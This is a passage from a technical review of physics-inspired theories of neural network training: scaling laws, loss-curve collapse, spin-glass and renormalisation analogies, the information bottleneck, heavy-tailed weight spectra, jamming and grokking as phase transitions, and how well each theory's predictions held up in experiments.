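To test the predictions, Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers from scratch on datasets of many sizes, retuning the training settings for each size. On WikiText, the 95% interval for the learning curve's exponent was 0.147 to 0.161, within the predicted range. On TinyStories, the predicted range was 0.172 to 0.198. The interval for the five smallest datasets was 0.177 to 0.195, within that range, but the exponent fell as they included more data. With all twelve datasets, the interval was 0.149 to 0.175, which barely overlaps the predicted range. They expect the learning curve to flatten somewhat once the horizon approaches the longest context the model can read.

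The theory also predicts a scaling collapse, in which separate curves fall onto one after rescaling. Let L_n be the model's loss when it sees exactly n previous tokens. Plotted against the amount of data D, these n-gram losses form a separate curve for each n, and the loss for longer contexts starts to fall only at larger D. Plotting n^γ × L_n against D/n^(2β) should put them on a single curve. The curves did collapse for the GPT-2-style models on both datasets, and the match visibly worsened when β was moved outside its measured range.

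This is a stricter test than comparing a single slope, and one architecture did not quite pass it. The curves of the LLaMA-style model on TinyStories lined up best with β at about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. With β at 0.65, the formula would give an exponent of 0.25, but the model's learning curve agrees with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

They also checked the assumption about learning within the horizon. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, the loss approached its final value faster than D^(−0.185), as the theory requires, although they had to fit each final value.

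The term "parameter-free" needs some qualification. γ is estimated from the losses of trained models, including those that supply the learning curves, because there are too many possible contexts of 16 tokens to count. Quite different kinds of models, including one based purely on counting, gave consistent entropy curves, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. For WikiText, however, the central value of γ rests on only three context lengths. WikiText's correlations also follow a power law that changes slope, and β is estimated from the part below about 32 tokens.

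The derivation concerns L − H_∞, the loss minus the irreducible loss, but the fits for both γ and the learning curves use L itself, in effect treating H_∞ as zero. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that omitting this constant can lower a fitted exponent by more than half. The comparison is still fair because both fits omit it, but it shows only that the slopes agree over the measured range, and the true exponents may be larger.

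The horizon also reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, in models of at most about a billion parameters. Current language models train on trillions of tokens and can process contexts of 100,000 or more. The formula's main advantage for forecasting is that one well-trained model is enough to estimate γ, whereas fitting a learning curve takes many runs. Despite these reservations, the result goes further than the earlier theories because both inputs were measured separately from the slope they predict.

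### Later measurements of the entropy law

No independent group seems to have tested the formula itself yet, but several studies from 2026 bear on its assumption about entropy. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) measured how well four language models predict books and scientific papers as the context grows about 4,000-fold. Prediction kept improving with no sign of a plateau. The information shared by neighbouring stretches of text grew as a power of their length, with an exponent of 0.60 to 0.66 for books. If the entropy law holds, this exponent equals 1 − γ, so γ is between 0.34 and 0.40. These values are somewhat higher than those for TinyStories and WikiText. The difference may come from the texts, and also from the method, since the irreducible part of the entropy cancels out of the shared information.

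*A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) found that the gain from each additional token of context falls roughly as 1/distance in ten text collections from six language families, whereas a γ of 0.3 would imply a slightly faster fall, as 1/distance^1.3. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) compared similar measurements with a theory based on random grammars and mostly found good agreement with a power law. For the Qwen and Llama models, however, the initial fall looked faster than a power law, which matters because Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from short contexts. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) cautions that entropy estimates converge extremely slowly, so it is unclear whether the apparent power law is a lasting property of language or an effect of limited samples.

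### When whole loss curves coincide

Apart from the kernel models, these theories mainly concern a model's loss at the end of training. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found that entire loss curves from models of different sizes can coincide when rescaled. They trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters on chess games and on small images converted to token sequences. Each model trained for roughly the length that makes the best use of computation at its size. They rescaled each curve by plotting the excess loss, divided by its final value, against the fraction of training completed.

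A short calculation explains why the curves should coincide if the learning rate is constant. Suppose that, in suitable units,

L(t, N) = L₀ + t^(−μ) + N^(−ν)

where t is the number of tokens seen so far. For a fixed amount of computation, the loss is lowest when μt^(−μ) = νN^(−ν). With r = ν/μ, the two terms at the end of training are therefore in the ratio r to 1 at every model size. At a fraction x of the way through training, the normalised loss is

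(r x^(−μ) + 1)/(r + 1)

and N has dropped out. If μ and ν are both 0.35, for example, every model has 1.62 times its final excess loss when it is a tenth of the way through training.

The calculation assumes the power laws, so it can't explain their exponents. The researchers also fitted L₀ and the best training length. The result is more than curve fitting because the collapse breaks easily. When they let training length grow too quickly with model size (as N^1.2, where the best exponent was 1.02), the curves separated. In another experiment, they replaced μP with a constant learning rate, and the curves of small networks separated even where the final losses were almost the same.

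If the learning rate decays to zero, the curves differ by less than two runs of the same model with different random seeds do. Qiu and colleagues call this supercollapse. Dividing each curve by its own final loss cancels the random fluctuations the run has already accumulated, and a low learning rate adds few new ones.

To explain why the collapse holds across learning-rate schedules, they used the noise calculation behind the "thermal" loss described earlier, in which noise raises the loss by a quarter of the product of the learning rate and the total gradient variance. They fitted the factor and got 0.21 instead of a quarter. With that single value and the measured gradient noise, they predicted the loss curves well across schedules, model sizes and training lengths. This is better evidence for the noise theory than the straight line fitted to GPT-2's final losses, although it comes from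 small models and one dataset.

The collapse also suggests that a well-defined limit exists as models and their data grow together. A theory of hyperparameter transfer seems to need such a limit.

Bergsma and colleagues, at the chip company Cerebras, tested the idea on language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. They found that curves coincide if three things match across sizes: the learning-rate schedule, the number of tokens per parameter, and a timescale set by weight decay,

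τ = B/(ηλD)

where B is the batch size in tokens, η the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. This τ is roughly the fraction of training over which the optimizer averages its past updates. The published curves of Meta's Llama 2 models don't coincide, and neither τ nor the number of tokens per parameter was the same across that family.

In the calculation above, the curves coincide exactly only after L₀ is subtracted, and Qiu and colleagues got their best match that way. Bergsma and colleagues, however, got their best match by dividing by the final loss without subtracting anything, which doesn't fit the theory. The collapse in larger models may therefore need a somewhat different explanation.

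Comparing rescaled loss curves has still been useful. During one run of a 1.8-billion-parameter model, the loss visibly rose only after 90% of training. Comparison with the rescaled curve of a 500-million-parameter model showed that the run had started to go wrong at about 60%, just when the job restarted on a different allocation of machines. This timing helped the team find a numerical fault that appeared only when the machines processed data in pieces of certain sizes. They fixed it and restarted from before the divergence, and the new run followed the reference curve closely.

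They also used the collapse to stop tuning runs early. They fitted a formula for the curve's shape to 111-million-parameter models and used it to estimate the final loss of larger models from partly finished runs. This identified a nearly optimal weight decay after 30% of training for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and after 10% for a 3.3-billion-parameter one. The simpler rule of choosing the run with the lowest loss at that point also worked early on for the larger model but failed for the smaller one.

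## Analogies that produced few or no confirmed predictions

Four well-known ideas began as analogies between neural networks and something from physics or information theory, and became popular before anyone had checked how well the analogy held. Simon and colleagues want every major development in a mechanics of learning to be "unambiguously verified in experiment". By that standard, three of these ideas mostly failed, and the fourth has had mixed results.

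### Loss surfaces as spin glasses

A spin glass is a magnet whose atoms interact with random strengths. Some pairs have lower energy when they point the same way and others when they point opposite ways, so no arrangement minimizes the energy of every pair, and the total energy has a huge number of local minima. The loss of a neural network is also non-convex, yet large networks that start from different random weights usually reach about the same loss. In the early 2010s nobody could explain why training didn't get stuck in minima with high loss.

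Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, applied a result from the physics of random functions to neural networks. A point of zero gradient is a minimum only if the loss curves upwards in every direction. If each direction were a coin toss, the chance of a minimum would be about 1 in 1,000 with 10 directions and 1 in 10³⁰ with 100. Alan Bray and David Dean did the proper calculation for random Gaussian functions in 2007 and found that the higher a zero-gradient point lies, the larger its share of directions that curve downwards. Nearly all the high zero-gradient points of these functions are therefore saddles, and the minima lie close to the lowest value.

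Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, tried to derive the connection. They wrote the output of a ReLU network as a sum over all the paths from an input to the output:

Y = q Σ X A w₁w₂…w_H

Here X is the input at the start of a path, and A is 1 if every neuron on the path is active and 0 otherwise. The w's are the weights along the path, H is the number of weight layers, and q is a constant. This formula is exact. To turn it into the energy of a known spin glass, they assumed that

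- the inputs are Gaussian, and every path has its own independent input,
- every path has the same chance of being active, whatever the input,
- a much smaller set of distinct weights could do the same job,
- those distinct weights occur about equally often throughout the network,
- the squares of the weights have a fixed sum.

The first assumption gives every path through the network its own independent input. A network with 100 inputs and two hidden layers of 50 neurons has 250,000 paths, so the model has 250,000 independent inputs instead of 100. The training labels also drop out of the final formula, so the predicted loss landscape would be the same if the labels were random.

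Theorems about spin glasses then imply that almost all minima in a very large network lie between the global minimum and −2√((H−1)/H), in units that grow with the size of the network. With H = 3, this range is about −1.657 to −1.633, so the worst of these minima is within 1.5% of the best.

Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 small networks on shrunken images of digits. The final losses clustered more tightly as the hidden layer grew from 25 to 500 neurons, and simulated spin glasses behaved similarly. But they had rescaled the losses with a fitted formula, and many theories would also predict less variation among larger networks. The experiment also couldn't test the predicted band of minima, because the networks had only one hidden layer. This corresponds to a spin glass with H = 2, which has just two mirror-image minima.

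Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015), in *Open Problem*, called the assumptions "possibly unrealistic" and asked whether theorists could drop some of them. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, tested the assumption about active paths, which implies that every ReLU neuron should be active on about the same share of the data. In networks trained on handwritten digits, that share varied widely between neurons. They also extended the derivation to other nonlinearities and found that the choice of nonlinearity does not affect the number of minima to leading order. They saw this as a limitation, because the choice can matter a great deal in practice.

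The claim about saddles seemed to have better support. Dauphin and colleagues had searched the loss surface of a small network for points of zero gradient and found that those with higher loss did have more downward directions. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, showed that such searches can stop where the gradient is smaller than at nearby points but not zero. In a linear network, where the true zero-gradient points can be calculated, the searches found them as long as the cut-off for "zero" was strict enough. In a nonlinear network, the searches mostly stopped at points where the gradient was not zero, and those points showed much the same relation between loss and downward directions. The points that Dauphin and colleagues measured may therefore not have been saddles.

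### Does training behave like a glass?

A glass that has cooled suddenly also shows ageing, which means that it changes more slowly as time passes. *Comparing Dynamics* (Baity-Jesi et al., 2018) looked for ageing in four networks, from a simple one to an 18-layer residual network, by measuring how far the weights moved between two times. It compared the results with those from a standard spin glass.

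The networks aged while the loss was falling, but stopped once it was almost zero, apart from changes in the strength of the gradient noise. The spin glass, by contrast, gets stuck well above its lowest energy and keeps ageing. Ageing also appeared in a very wide network of a type thought to have no barriers between minima, so it isn't evidence of a rough landscape. The slowdown probably came from a growing number of nearly flat directions. That network behaved like a glass only when the researchers cut it to 10 hidden neurons, and its loss then stayed well above zero. They conjectured a phase transition between small and large networks, which led to the comparison with jamming in the next section.

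Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, ran a larger comparison with ordinary glasses, using about 10,000 small networks and artificial noise with a known temperature. They did not find the defining sign of a glass, which would be that the time the weights take to become uncorrelated with their earlier values diverges at a non-zero temperature. Nor were the weights temporarily trapped, as particles in a glass are. The networks did show some ageing at low temperatures. The fraction of weights still close to their earlier values fell as time to the power −0.48, close to the −0.5 that a simplified theory of glasses predicts. But weights moving at random with no landscape also give −0.5 at long times, which weakens the evidence for the analogy. A second exponent also matched, but Kerr Winter and Janssen traced that match to their penalty on large weights.

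The qualitative idea that bad minima rarely trap large networks survives, but according to Huang and Deng, there is now a better explanation for it. Quynh Nguyen proved that in sufficiently large networks with piecewise-linear units, all the global minima belong to one connected region, and experiments have found low-loss paths between separately trained solutions. Neither result relies on a spin-glass model. Saddles do matter in the solvable networks described earlier, but they come from the structure of the data and the architecture rather than from randomness. The mathematics of spin glasses has been more useful than the analogy's picture of the loss landscape, since dynamical mean-field theory, which now describes feature learning in wide networks, began as a method for studying them.

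### Deep learning as renormalisation

Renormalisation is a way to find out which details of a physical system still matter at large scales. *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (2019) describes its simplest version, in which a physicist divides a grid of tiny magnets, or spins, into blocks of four and replaces each block with its average. The physicist then works out how the blocks affect one another and repeats the process, which is called coarse-graining.

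For a chain of spins whose neighbours interact with strength J, removing every other spin gives a new chain with strength J′, where

tanh J′ = tanh² J

If J starts at 1, it falls to 0.66, then 0.35, then 0.11. From far enough away, the spins look independent.

Deep networks also seem to build coarse features, such as faces, out of fine ones, such as edges. Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, made this precise for stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines, an early kind of network that learns without labels. Each machine has visible units v, which hold the data, and hidden units h, which summarise them, and an energy function E(v, h) connects the two. The physicist Leo Kadanoff had proposed a form of renormalisation that connects fine spins to coarse ones through a function T(v, h). Mehta and Schwab set

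T(v, h) = −E(v, h) + H(v)

where H(v) is the energy function that describes the data. The hidden units and the coarse spins then have exactly the same probability distribution.

The mapping is correct, but it's hard to see what experiment could refute it. The equation defines T, so it holds for any weights, including random ones, and it doesn't require the hidden units to represent large-scale features. Mehta and Schwab trained a stack with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units on a simulated two-dimensional magnet, and its hidden units came to respond to compact blocks of spins. This is suggestive, but it is only one example, and they had made no quantitative prediction.

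Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, objected that renormalisation has little to do with learning from unlabelled data. Physicists first decide that they want to predict large-scale behaviour, then discard whatever doesn't help. For example, someone who wants to know whether a liquid will burn a finger needs only its temperature, but without that question there is no reason to keep the temperature and discard the rest. On this view, renormalisation is closer to supervised learning, in which the labels determine what is relevant. Schwab and Mehta defended the mathematics, replying that the criticism misunderstood Kadanoff's method, but their reply offered no prediction.

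In 2018, Satoshi Iso, Shotaro Shiba and Sumito Yokoo tested the analogy between renormalisation and neural networks. Renormalising a two-dimensional magnet moves its effective temperature away from the critical temperature, at which the magnet loses its magnetisation. The researchers trained a restricted Boltzmann machine on simulated magnets at many temperatures, then repeatedly passed patterns through it. The patterns' effective temperature moved towards the critical value, the opposite of what renormalisation does.

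More recent work uses renormalisation as a method of calculation. In 2024 Jessica Howard and colleagues applied it to kernel regression, which describes networks in the lazy regime. They removed the patterns that are too weak to learn from the given data and found that, in simple cases, these act like a stronger penalty on large weights. The invented kernel from the section on solvable networks shows how this works. It had ten patterns with eigenvalue 1, a thousand with eigenvalue 0.001, and 19 training examples. The weak eigenvalues add up to 1, so a penalty of strength 1 can replace them all:

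10/(1 + κ) + 1/κ = 19

The solution is κ ≈ 0.1. Here coarse-graining gives a number that an experimenter can check, but the kernel theory had already given the same number.

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022), by Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin, treats each layer as one step of a process similar to renormalisation. Its calculations imply that a network's departures from infinite-width behaviour grow with the ratio of depth to width, so a network of 10 layers and width 1,000 should depart about as much as one of 100 layers and width 10,000. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025) applies renormalisation to scaling laws. Unlike Mehta and Schwab's mapping, these theories make predictions that measurements could contradict. The analogy has also helped physicists. *Machine Learning for Quantum Matter* (2020) describes a layered generative model, based on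 renormalisation, that they used to speed up simulations of magnets.

### Fitting and compression

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another. In 1999 Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed the information bottleneck, the idea that a good summary T of an input X should keep as much information as possible about the answer Y and as little as possible about everything else in X. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that networks find such summaries in two phases. The hidden layers first gain information about the answer during a short fitting phase, then lose information about the input during a much longer compression phase. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to random motion caused by SGD noise, and argued that compression is why networks do well on new data.

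Their main example was a small tanh network with 12 binary inputs. To estimate the information, they divided the range of each neuron's output into 30 bins and counted how often the output fell into each bin. The estimate needs bins because a network without internal noise usually gives every input a slightly different output. The exact output then identifies the input, and no information is lost.

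In 2018 Andrew Saxe, who had earlier solved the deep linear network, and a new group of co-authors tested these claims in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*. They reproduced the compression with tanh units, but it mostly disappeared with ReLU units. A single neuron is enough to show why. Suppose it multiplies its input by a weight w, and the input is equally likely to be ±0.2, ±0.4, ±0.6 or ±0.8. With bins of the same width as in the 2017 experiment, the measured information is:

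| Weight w | tanh neuron | ReLU neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 bits | 0.5 bits |
| 1 | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| 10 | 1 bit | 2 bits |

As the weight grows, the tanh neuron's outputs first spread over more bins and then move towards −1 or 1, into the two outermost bins. The measured information rises and then falls, even though the neuron has learned nothing. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so they stay spread out.

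The other results were just as damaging. Tanh networks compressed equally well in full-batch training, which lacks the noise that was supposed to cause compression. Some linear networks did well on new data without compressing. When part of the input was irrelevant to the task, networks did lose information about it, but during fitting rather than in a later phase.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied, in the public review of the paper, that the ReLU result came from poor estimates of the information. Later work partly supports them. In 2019 Ivan Chelombiev and colleagues used bins that adapt to each layer's outputs and found compression in some ReLU networks, though not consistently. In 2022 Stephan Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks whose neurons can take only a limited set of values, which let them calculate the information exactly. The output layer compressed in every experiment, but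 whether the hidden layers did depended on the activation function. Binning alone therefore does not explain the original observation, but compression is not a general law of training.

Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues gave the most useful interpretation of compression in 2019. They added a little noise to each neuron, which makes the information well defined, and found that compression occurs when the network gathers inputs of the same class into tight clusters. Researchers can measure this clustering without estimating information. The bottleneck idea has also been useful in practice. In 2016, Alexander Alemi and colleagues turned it into a training method that adds noise and penalises the information that gets through.

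### Heavy-tailed weight spectra

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney studied the weights of trained networks. For each layer's weight matrix W, they computed the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which show how strongly the layer amplifies signals in different directions. If the weights are random and independent, the eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which ends at a sharp edge. In well-trained networks, they instead found a long tail of large eigenvalues whose density falls roughly as λ^(−α). Physicists often see such tails in strongly correlated systems, and Martin and Mahoney proposed that training builds up correlations among the weights in a series of phases. A smaller α, which typically lies between 2 and 6, should indicate a better-trained layer.

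This leads to the prediction that one can judge a network from its weights, without any data. Martin, Tongsu Peng and Mahoney tested this prediction in 2021 on hundreds of published image and language models. A measure that combines α with the size of the largest eigenvalue ranked models well within a family of similar design. It also separated well-trained from poorly trained models better than measures based only on the size of the weights. For example, it flagged many layers of the first GPT model as poorly trained, which was trained on much less data than GPT-2.

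However, the models within a family usually differ in depth, and deeper ones tend to be more accurate, so any measure that follows depth will rank them well. Martin and Mahoney found this kind of problem themselves when they analysed the models from a 2020 contest on predicting generalisation. The size of the largest eigenvalue ranked models well across the whole collection but could rank them badly among networks of equal depth, while the exponent α did the reverse. Neither is a general measure of quality, and a fair test has to vary one factor at a time.

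The fitted exponent also depends on the matrix's shape, so it can differ between two layers that are equally well trained. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the eigenvalues of a square random matrix run from 0 to 4 in suitable units, while those of one four times as tall as it is wide run from 0.25 to 2.25. In 2025 Yuanzhe Hu and colleagues corrected for this by computing the exponents from smaller blocks of a fixed shape. They used the corrected values to decide how many weights to remove from each layer of LLaMA-7B, a language model, and the resulting perplexity was 17.3% lower than with the best earlier method. This is a practical success, but it doesn't show that the tails arise for the proposed reason.

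Theorists have proposed several explanations for the heavy tails. Mert Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues proved in 2021 that SGD can produce heavy tails even in linear regression on Gaussian data, and that the tails get heavier as η/B rises. But their result describes how the weights fluctuate during training, not how the eigenvalues of a single matrix are distributed. In 2024 Vignesh Kothapalli and colleagues showed that heavy-tailed eigenvalues do not require gradient noise, by producing them in two-layer networks after a few full-batch steps at a large learning rate. In 2025 Liam Hodgkinson, Zhichao Wang and Mahoney proposed a model in which the tails come from correlations in the data and properties of training. No theory yet seems able to predict α for a realistic network before training.

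### Quantities without a natural scale

Weights and neuron outputs lack the natural units of measurement that physical systems often have, such as the diameter of a particle in a glass or the fixed spacing of spins in a magnet, so researchers have to choose a unit. Kerr Winter and Janssen had to decide how far a weight can move and still count as close to its earlier value, a choice they call "somewhat arbitrary". Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had to choose the width of a bin, Frye and colleagues the cut-off below which a gradient counts as zero, and Martin and Mahoney the point where the tail begins. In the information bottleneck and the search for saddles, this choice could change the conclusion. Repeating the measurement with several choices is an easy safeguard, and Kerr Winter and Janssen did so.

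Choromanska and colleagues checked one of the assumptions in their spin-glass theory by restricting 95% of a network's weights to three values, which reduced accuracy by less than 2.5%. Testing the assumption about active neurons requires only counting how often each neuron is active, but the test by Baskerville and colleagues came six years after the theory.

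## Phase transitions in training

Researchers often call any abrupt change in a training curve a phase transition. Physicists use the term more narrowly, and an abrupt change can fail their tests for it.

### What the term means in physics

A phase transition is an abrupt change in the state of a large system as some condition, the control parameter, varies slowly. An order parameter is a measurable quantity that distinguishes the two phases. As iron heats up, for example, its magnetisation falls, reaching zero at about 770 °C. Here temperature is the control parameter and magnetisation is the order parameter.

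The change is perfectly sharp only in an infinite system. Suppose that N particles are all in one of two states, and that the second state costs g more energy per particle, in units of the temperature. The probability of finding the system in the second state is

1/(1 + e^(Ng))

The probability follows an S-shaped curve in g for any number of particles N. With 10 particles, it falls from 90% to 10% when g changes by 0.44, but with 1,000 particles a change of 0.0044 is enough. This steepening with size is the mark of a phase transition. A single mode in a deep linear network also follows an S-curve, but its steepness depends on the strength of the mode, not on the number of neurons.

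At a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps and the two phases can coexist, as ice and water do at 0 °C. At a continuous transition, the order parameter changes without a jump, fluctuations grow without limit, and several quantities follow power laws.

Theories of both kinds usually describe the state a system settles into, not how long it takes to get there. For example, very pure water can stay liquid far below 0 °C until something triggers freezing. Most of the sudden changes that interest AI researchers happen as training proceeds, so even a correct theory of the phases may not predict them.

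Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, adapted the physicists' procedure to neural networks. Following them, anyone who wants to call a change a phase transition should

1. choose a control parameter, and a measure of size that can grow while the kind of task and the training method stay the same,
2. measure an order parameter that reflects the network's internal state and not only its accuracy,
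3. show that the change steepens with size around a fixed value of the control parameter,
4. show that the differences between runs peak there, and that the peak keeps growing with size,
5. only then ask whether the transition is first-order or continuous.

### Jamming

Loose balls in a box lock into a solid when packed tightly enough, a transition physicists call jamming. *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape* (Geiger, Spigler and colleagues, 2018) compares this to a network that can no longer fit its training data. Just as two balls must not overlap, the network must classify each example correctly by some margin. The number of examples per weight, P/N, corresponds to the density of the balls. The order parameter is the number of examples that miss the margin, divided by the number of weights.

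The theory limits where the transition can occur. A network that gets stuck with a positive loss is at a minimum, where the loss can't curve downwards in any direction. In a network with N weights, the nonlinearity contributes downward curvature along a fraction C₀ of the N directions. Each example that misses the margin adds upward curvature in only one direction, so cancelling the downward curvature takes at least C₀N such examples. There are only P examples, so a network with more than P/C₀ weights can't get stuck. For ReLU networks C₀ is 1/2, but kinks in the loss can stabilize up to a quarter of the directions, which loosens the limit to 4P weights.

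With random labels, training first failed when there were between 2.8 and 2.9 examples per weight, so a network with 8,000 weights could fit about 23,000 examples. The theory guarantees only 2,000. It was more accurate about the order parameter, which it predicted would jump from zero to between 0.25 and 1. The order parameter jumped to about 0.75 with random labels and 0.5 with handwritten digits. Geiger and colleagues measured the jump mainly in networks of about 8,000 weights, so they did not test whether it is steeper in larger networks.

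Near the transition, the networks also followed power laws like those of jammed balls. The exponents, which no theory had predicted, were about 0.3 and 0.2, compared with 0.42 and 0.41 for balls. They changed when tanh units replaced ReLU units.

In *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018) found that test error peaks sharply at the same point. As a network grows, its test error falls, rises to this peak and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. They could not predict where the peak would be for real images, which need far fewer weights to fit than random labels do. According to Huang and Deng, theorists can derive the peak rigorously for linear regression and kernel methods, but there is no complete theory for deep nonlinear networks.

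A few months later, Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, did predict some exponents. Networks that start from different random weights end up with slightly different outputs. In the lazy regime, these differences shrink like one over the square root of the width, or N^(−1/4), because the number of weights grows as the square of the width. The extra test error is proportional to the difference squared, so it should shrink as N^(−1/2). For handwritten digits, the measured error followed

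0.054 + 6.4 N^(−1/2) − 49 N^(−3/4)

This is a weak test of the exponent because all three constants are fitted and the last term is still a quarter the size of the second at a million weights. A better test was to average the outputs of 20 networks, which should remove most of the differences. The error beyond the peak then became nearly flat.

Researchers have argued that the size of the network's output diverges as 1/(N − N*), where N is the number of weights and N* is its value at the transition. *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning* (2020) reports measurements consistent with an inverse power law, but adds that early stopping, SGD and weight decay each remove the divergence. Ordinary training uses at least one of these, so the transition is blurred, much as a magnetic field blurs the transition in iron.

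### Grokking as a change of phase

Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described grokking in 2022. They trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo a prime number, where results wrap around like hours on a clock. In one run, the network fitted its training examples within a thousand steps but took nearly a million to do as well on examples left out of training.

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, proposed that the network's settled state changes abruptly as the amount of data, the noise or the width varies. In their main example, a teacher's output depends on a single direction in the input, through a linear part and a smaller cubic part. The order parameter is the overlap between a student neuron's weights and that direction. They showed that, in a suitable limit, everything depends on one combination of the settings:

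u = n²σ_a² / (σ⁴dN)

Here n is the number of examples, d the number of input dimensions, N the number of neurons, σ² the strength of the training noise and σ_a²/N the variance that weight decay alone would give the output weights. Below a critical u of about 30.2, all the neurons have overlaps with the teacher near zero. Above it, some neurons line up with the teacher while the overlaps of the others stay near zero, like droplets forming in vapour.

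In experiments with 3,000 examples, 150 dimensions and 700 neurons, the critical value corresponds to σ² = 0.18. When 200 networks were trained at each of several sizes, a change appeared around 0.18 and steepened with network size, as the definition of a phase transition requires. This is a real success for the theory, which predicted the location without any fitting.

It is only a partial theory of grokking. It describes networks that have finished training, so it doesn't predict how many training steps grokking takes. One of its approximations also removes the gap between training and test error, which is the defining feature of grokking.

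Bi and colleagues applied the full checklist to addition modulo p. They treated p as the system size and used the fraction of all possible sums included in the training set as the control parameter. Their order parameter measures how far the network's internal activity concentrates in its five strongest directions. For each setting, they trained 50 copies of a two-layer transformer from different random weights. The order parameter changed more steeply with the training fraction as p grew. They also plotted a ratio that describes the spread between runs, and the curves for different p crossed near a training fraction of 0.39. In a second experiment, with p up to 397, the crossing was near 0.42. The variation between runs kept growing with p, and a power law fitted this growth much better than a curve that levels off.

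This is the most careful evidence that grokking involves a phase transition, but it has gaps. Bi and colleagues tried only one formula for a curve that levels off. They kept the network's width at 128, so the largest tasks may also have strained its capacity. They could not settle the order of the transition, because one measure pointed to a first-order transition but the runs did not divide into two groups. The lack of two groups doesn't refute Rubin and colleagues, who predict a mixture of neurons within each network, not a mixture of networks. Because Bi and colleagues measured the final state, their boundary shows how much data a network needs, not when it will grok.

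### When grokking happens

Ziming Liu and colleagues offered an early theory of the timing in 2022. In their toy model, the network learns ordinary addition by assigning each number a position in space. Two training examples with the same sum, such as 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, pull the four positions into a parallelogram. With enough examples, the numbers become evenly spaced along a line, and the network can add pairs it has never seen. For ten numbers, the theory predicts that this requires about 40% of the possible examples, and that learning becomes very slow near that threshold. Their measurements roughly agreed with these predictions. The threshold is close to the 0.39 to 0.42 above, but probably by coincidence. The number of possible examples grows as the square of the number of positions, so in this model a larger task should need a smaller fraction of them.

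Tanishq Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a network groks when it starts in the lazy regime and later moves into the rich one. In their theory, the network first fits the training examples with its initial features, which suit the task badly, and does well on new examples only after those features change. The theory correctly predicts that making a network lazier, by scaling up its output, lengthens the delay between fitting the training examples and doing well on new ones. Kumar and colleagues also produced grokking without weight decay, a result that theories based on shrinking weights can't explain. Their theory predicts whether the delay will grow or shrink, but it doesn't give a general formula for its length.

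Weight decay gives the closest thing to such a formula. Once a network has fitted its training data, the loss hardly changes along some directions in weight space, and only weight decay still acts on them. Each step multiplies that part of the weights by 1 − ηλ, where λ is again the strength of the decay. Shrinking it from size V₀ to size V₁ therefore takes about

ln(V₀/V₁)/(ηλ)

steps. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, a tenfold reduction takes about 2,300 steps, and with λ = 0.1 it takes 23,000. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solved this process exactly for linear models with momentum and found that the delay in modular addition followed the predicted scaling.

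The predicted scaling of the grokking delay holds up better than the predicted constants. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) reports that under AdamW the weights shrank at only about a quarter of the rate derived for plain SGD. Its exponential fits had a median R² of 0.97, but this covers only 39 fits already selected for an R² above 0.9. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), the delay correlated with the logarithm of the ratio of weight norms at 0.91 across seven moduli.

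*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) held the weight norm at chosen values instead of letting it shrink. The delay before grokking rose steeply with the norm, with a fitted exponent of about 7.5 in one architecture and 15 in another. Someone who has already seen a network grok can therefore predict fairly well the effect of doubling its weight decay, but a prediction for a new architecture requires a new measurement.

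Correctly predicting when grokking occurs does little to show which theory is right. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) points out that models with fixed features and models that learn features both give a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ). Distinguishing between the two requires measuring whether the features change.

### A transition in the spectrum of the weights

Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, studied a transition whose time can be calculated. They used a linear student with one weight matrix, and a teacher whose matrix contains a single pattern. At each step of gradient descent,

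W(next) = (1 − η)W + ηW*

where W is the student's matrix and W* the teacher's. The random initial weights shrink while the teacher's pattern grows. At first the pattern is hidden, in the sense that the student's strongest direction is unrelated to the teacher's. Random matrix theory gives the point at which one eigenvalue of WWᵀ separates from the rest and its direction begins to line up with the teacher. For η below 1, this happens after

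t = −ln(1 + r^(1/4) σ_W) / ln(1 − η)

steps, where r is the ratio of the matrix's height to its width and σ_W sets the size of the initial weights. With r = 0.5, σ_W = 1 and η = 0.01, the eigenvalue separates after about 61 steps. In simulations of a single step, the largest eigenvalue and its alignment followed the theory without any fitting.

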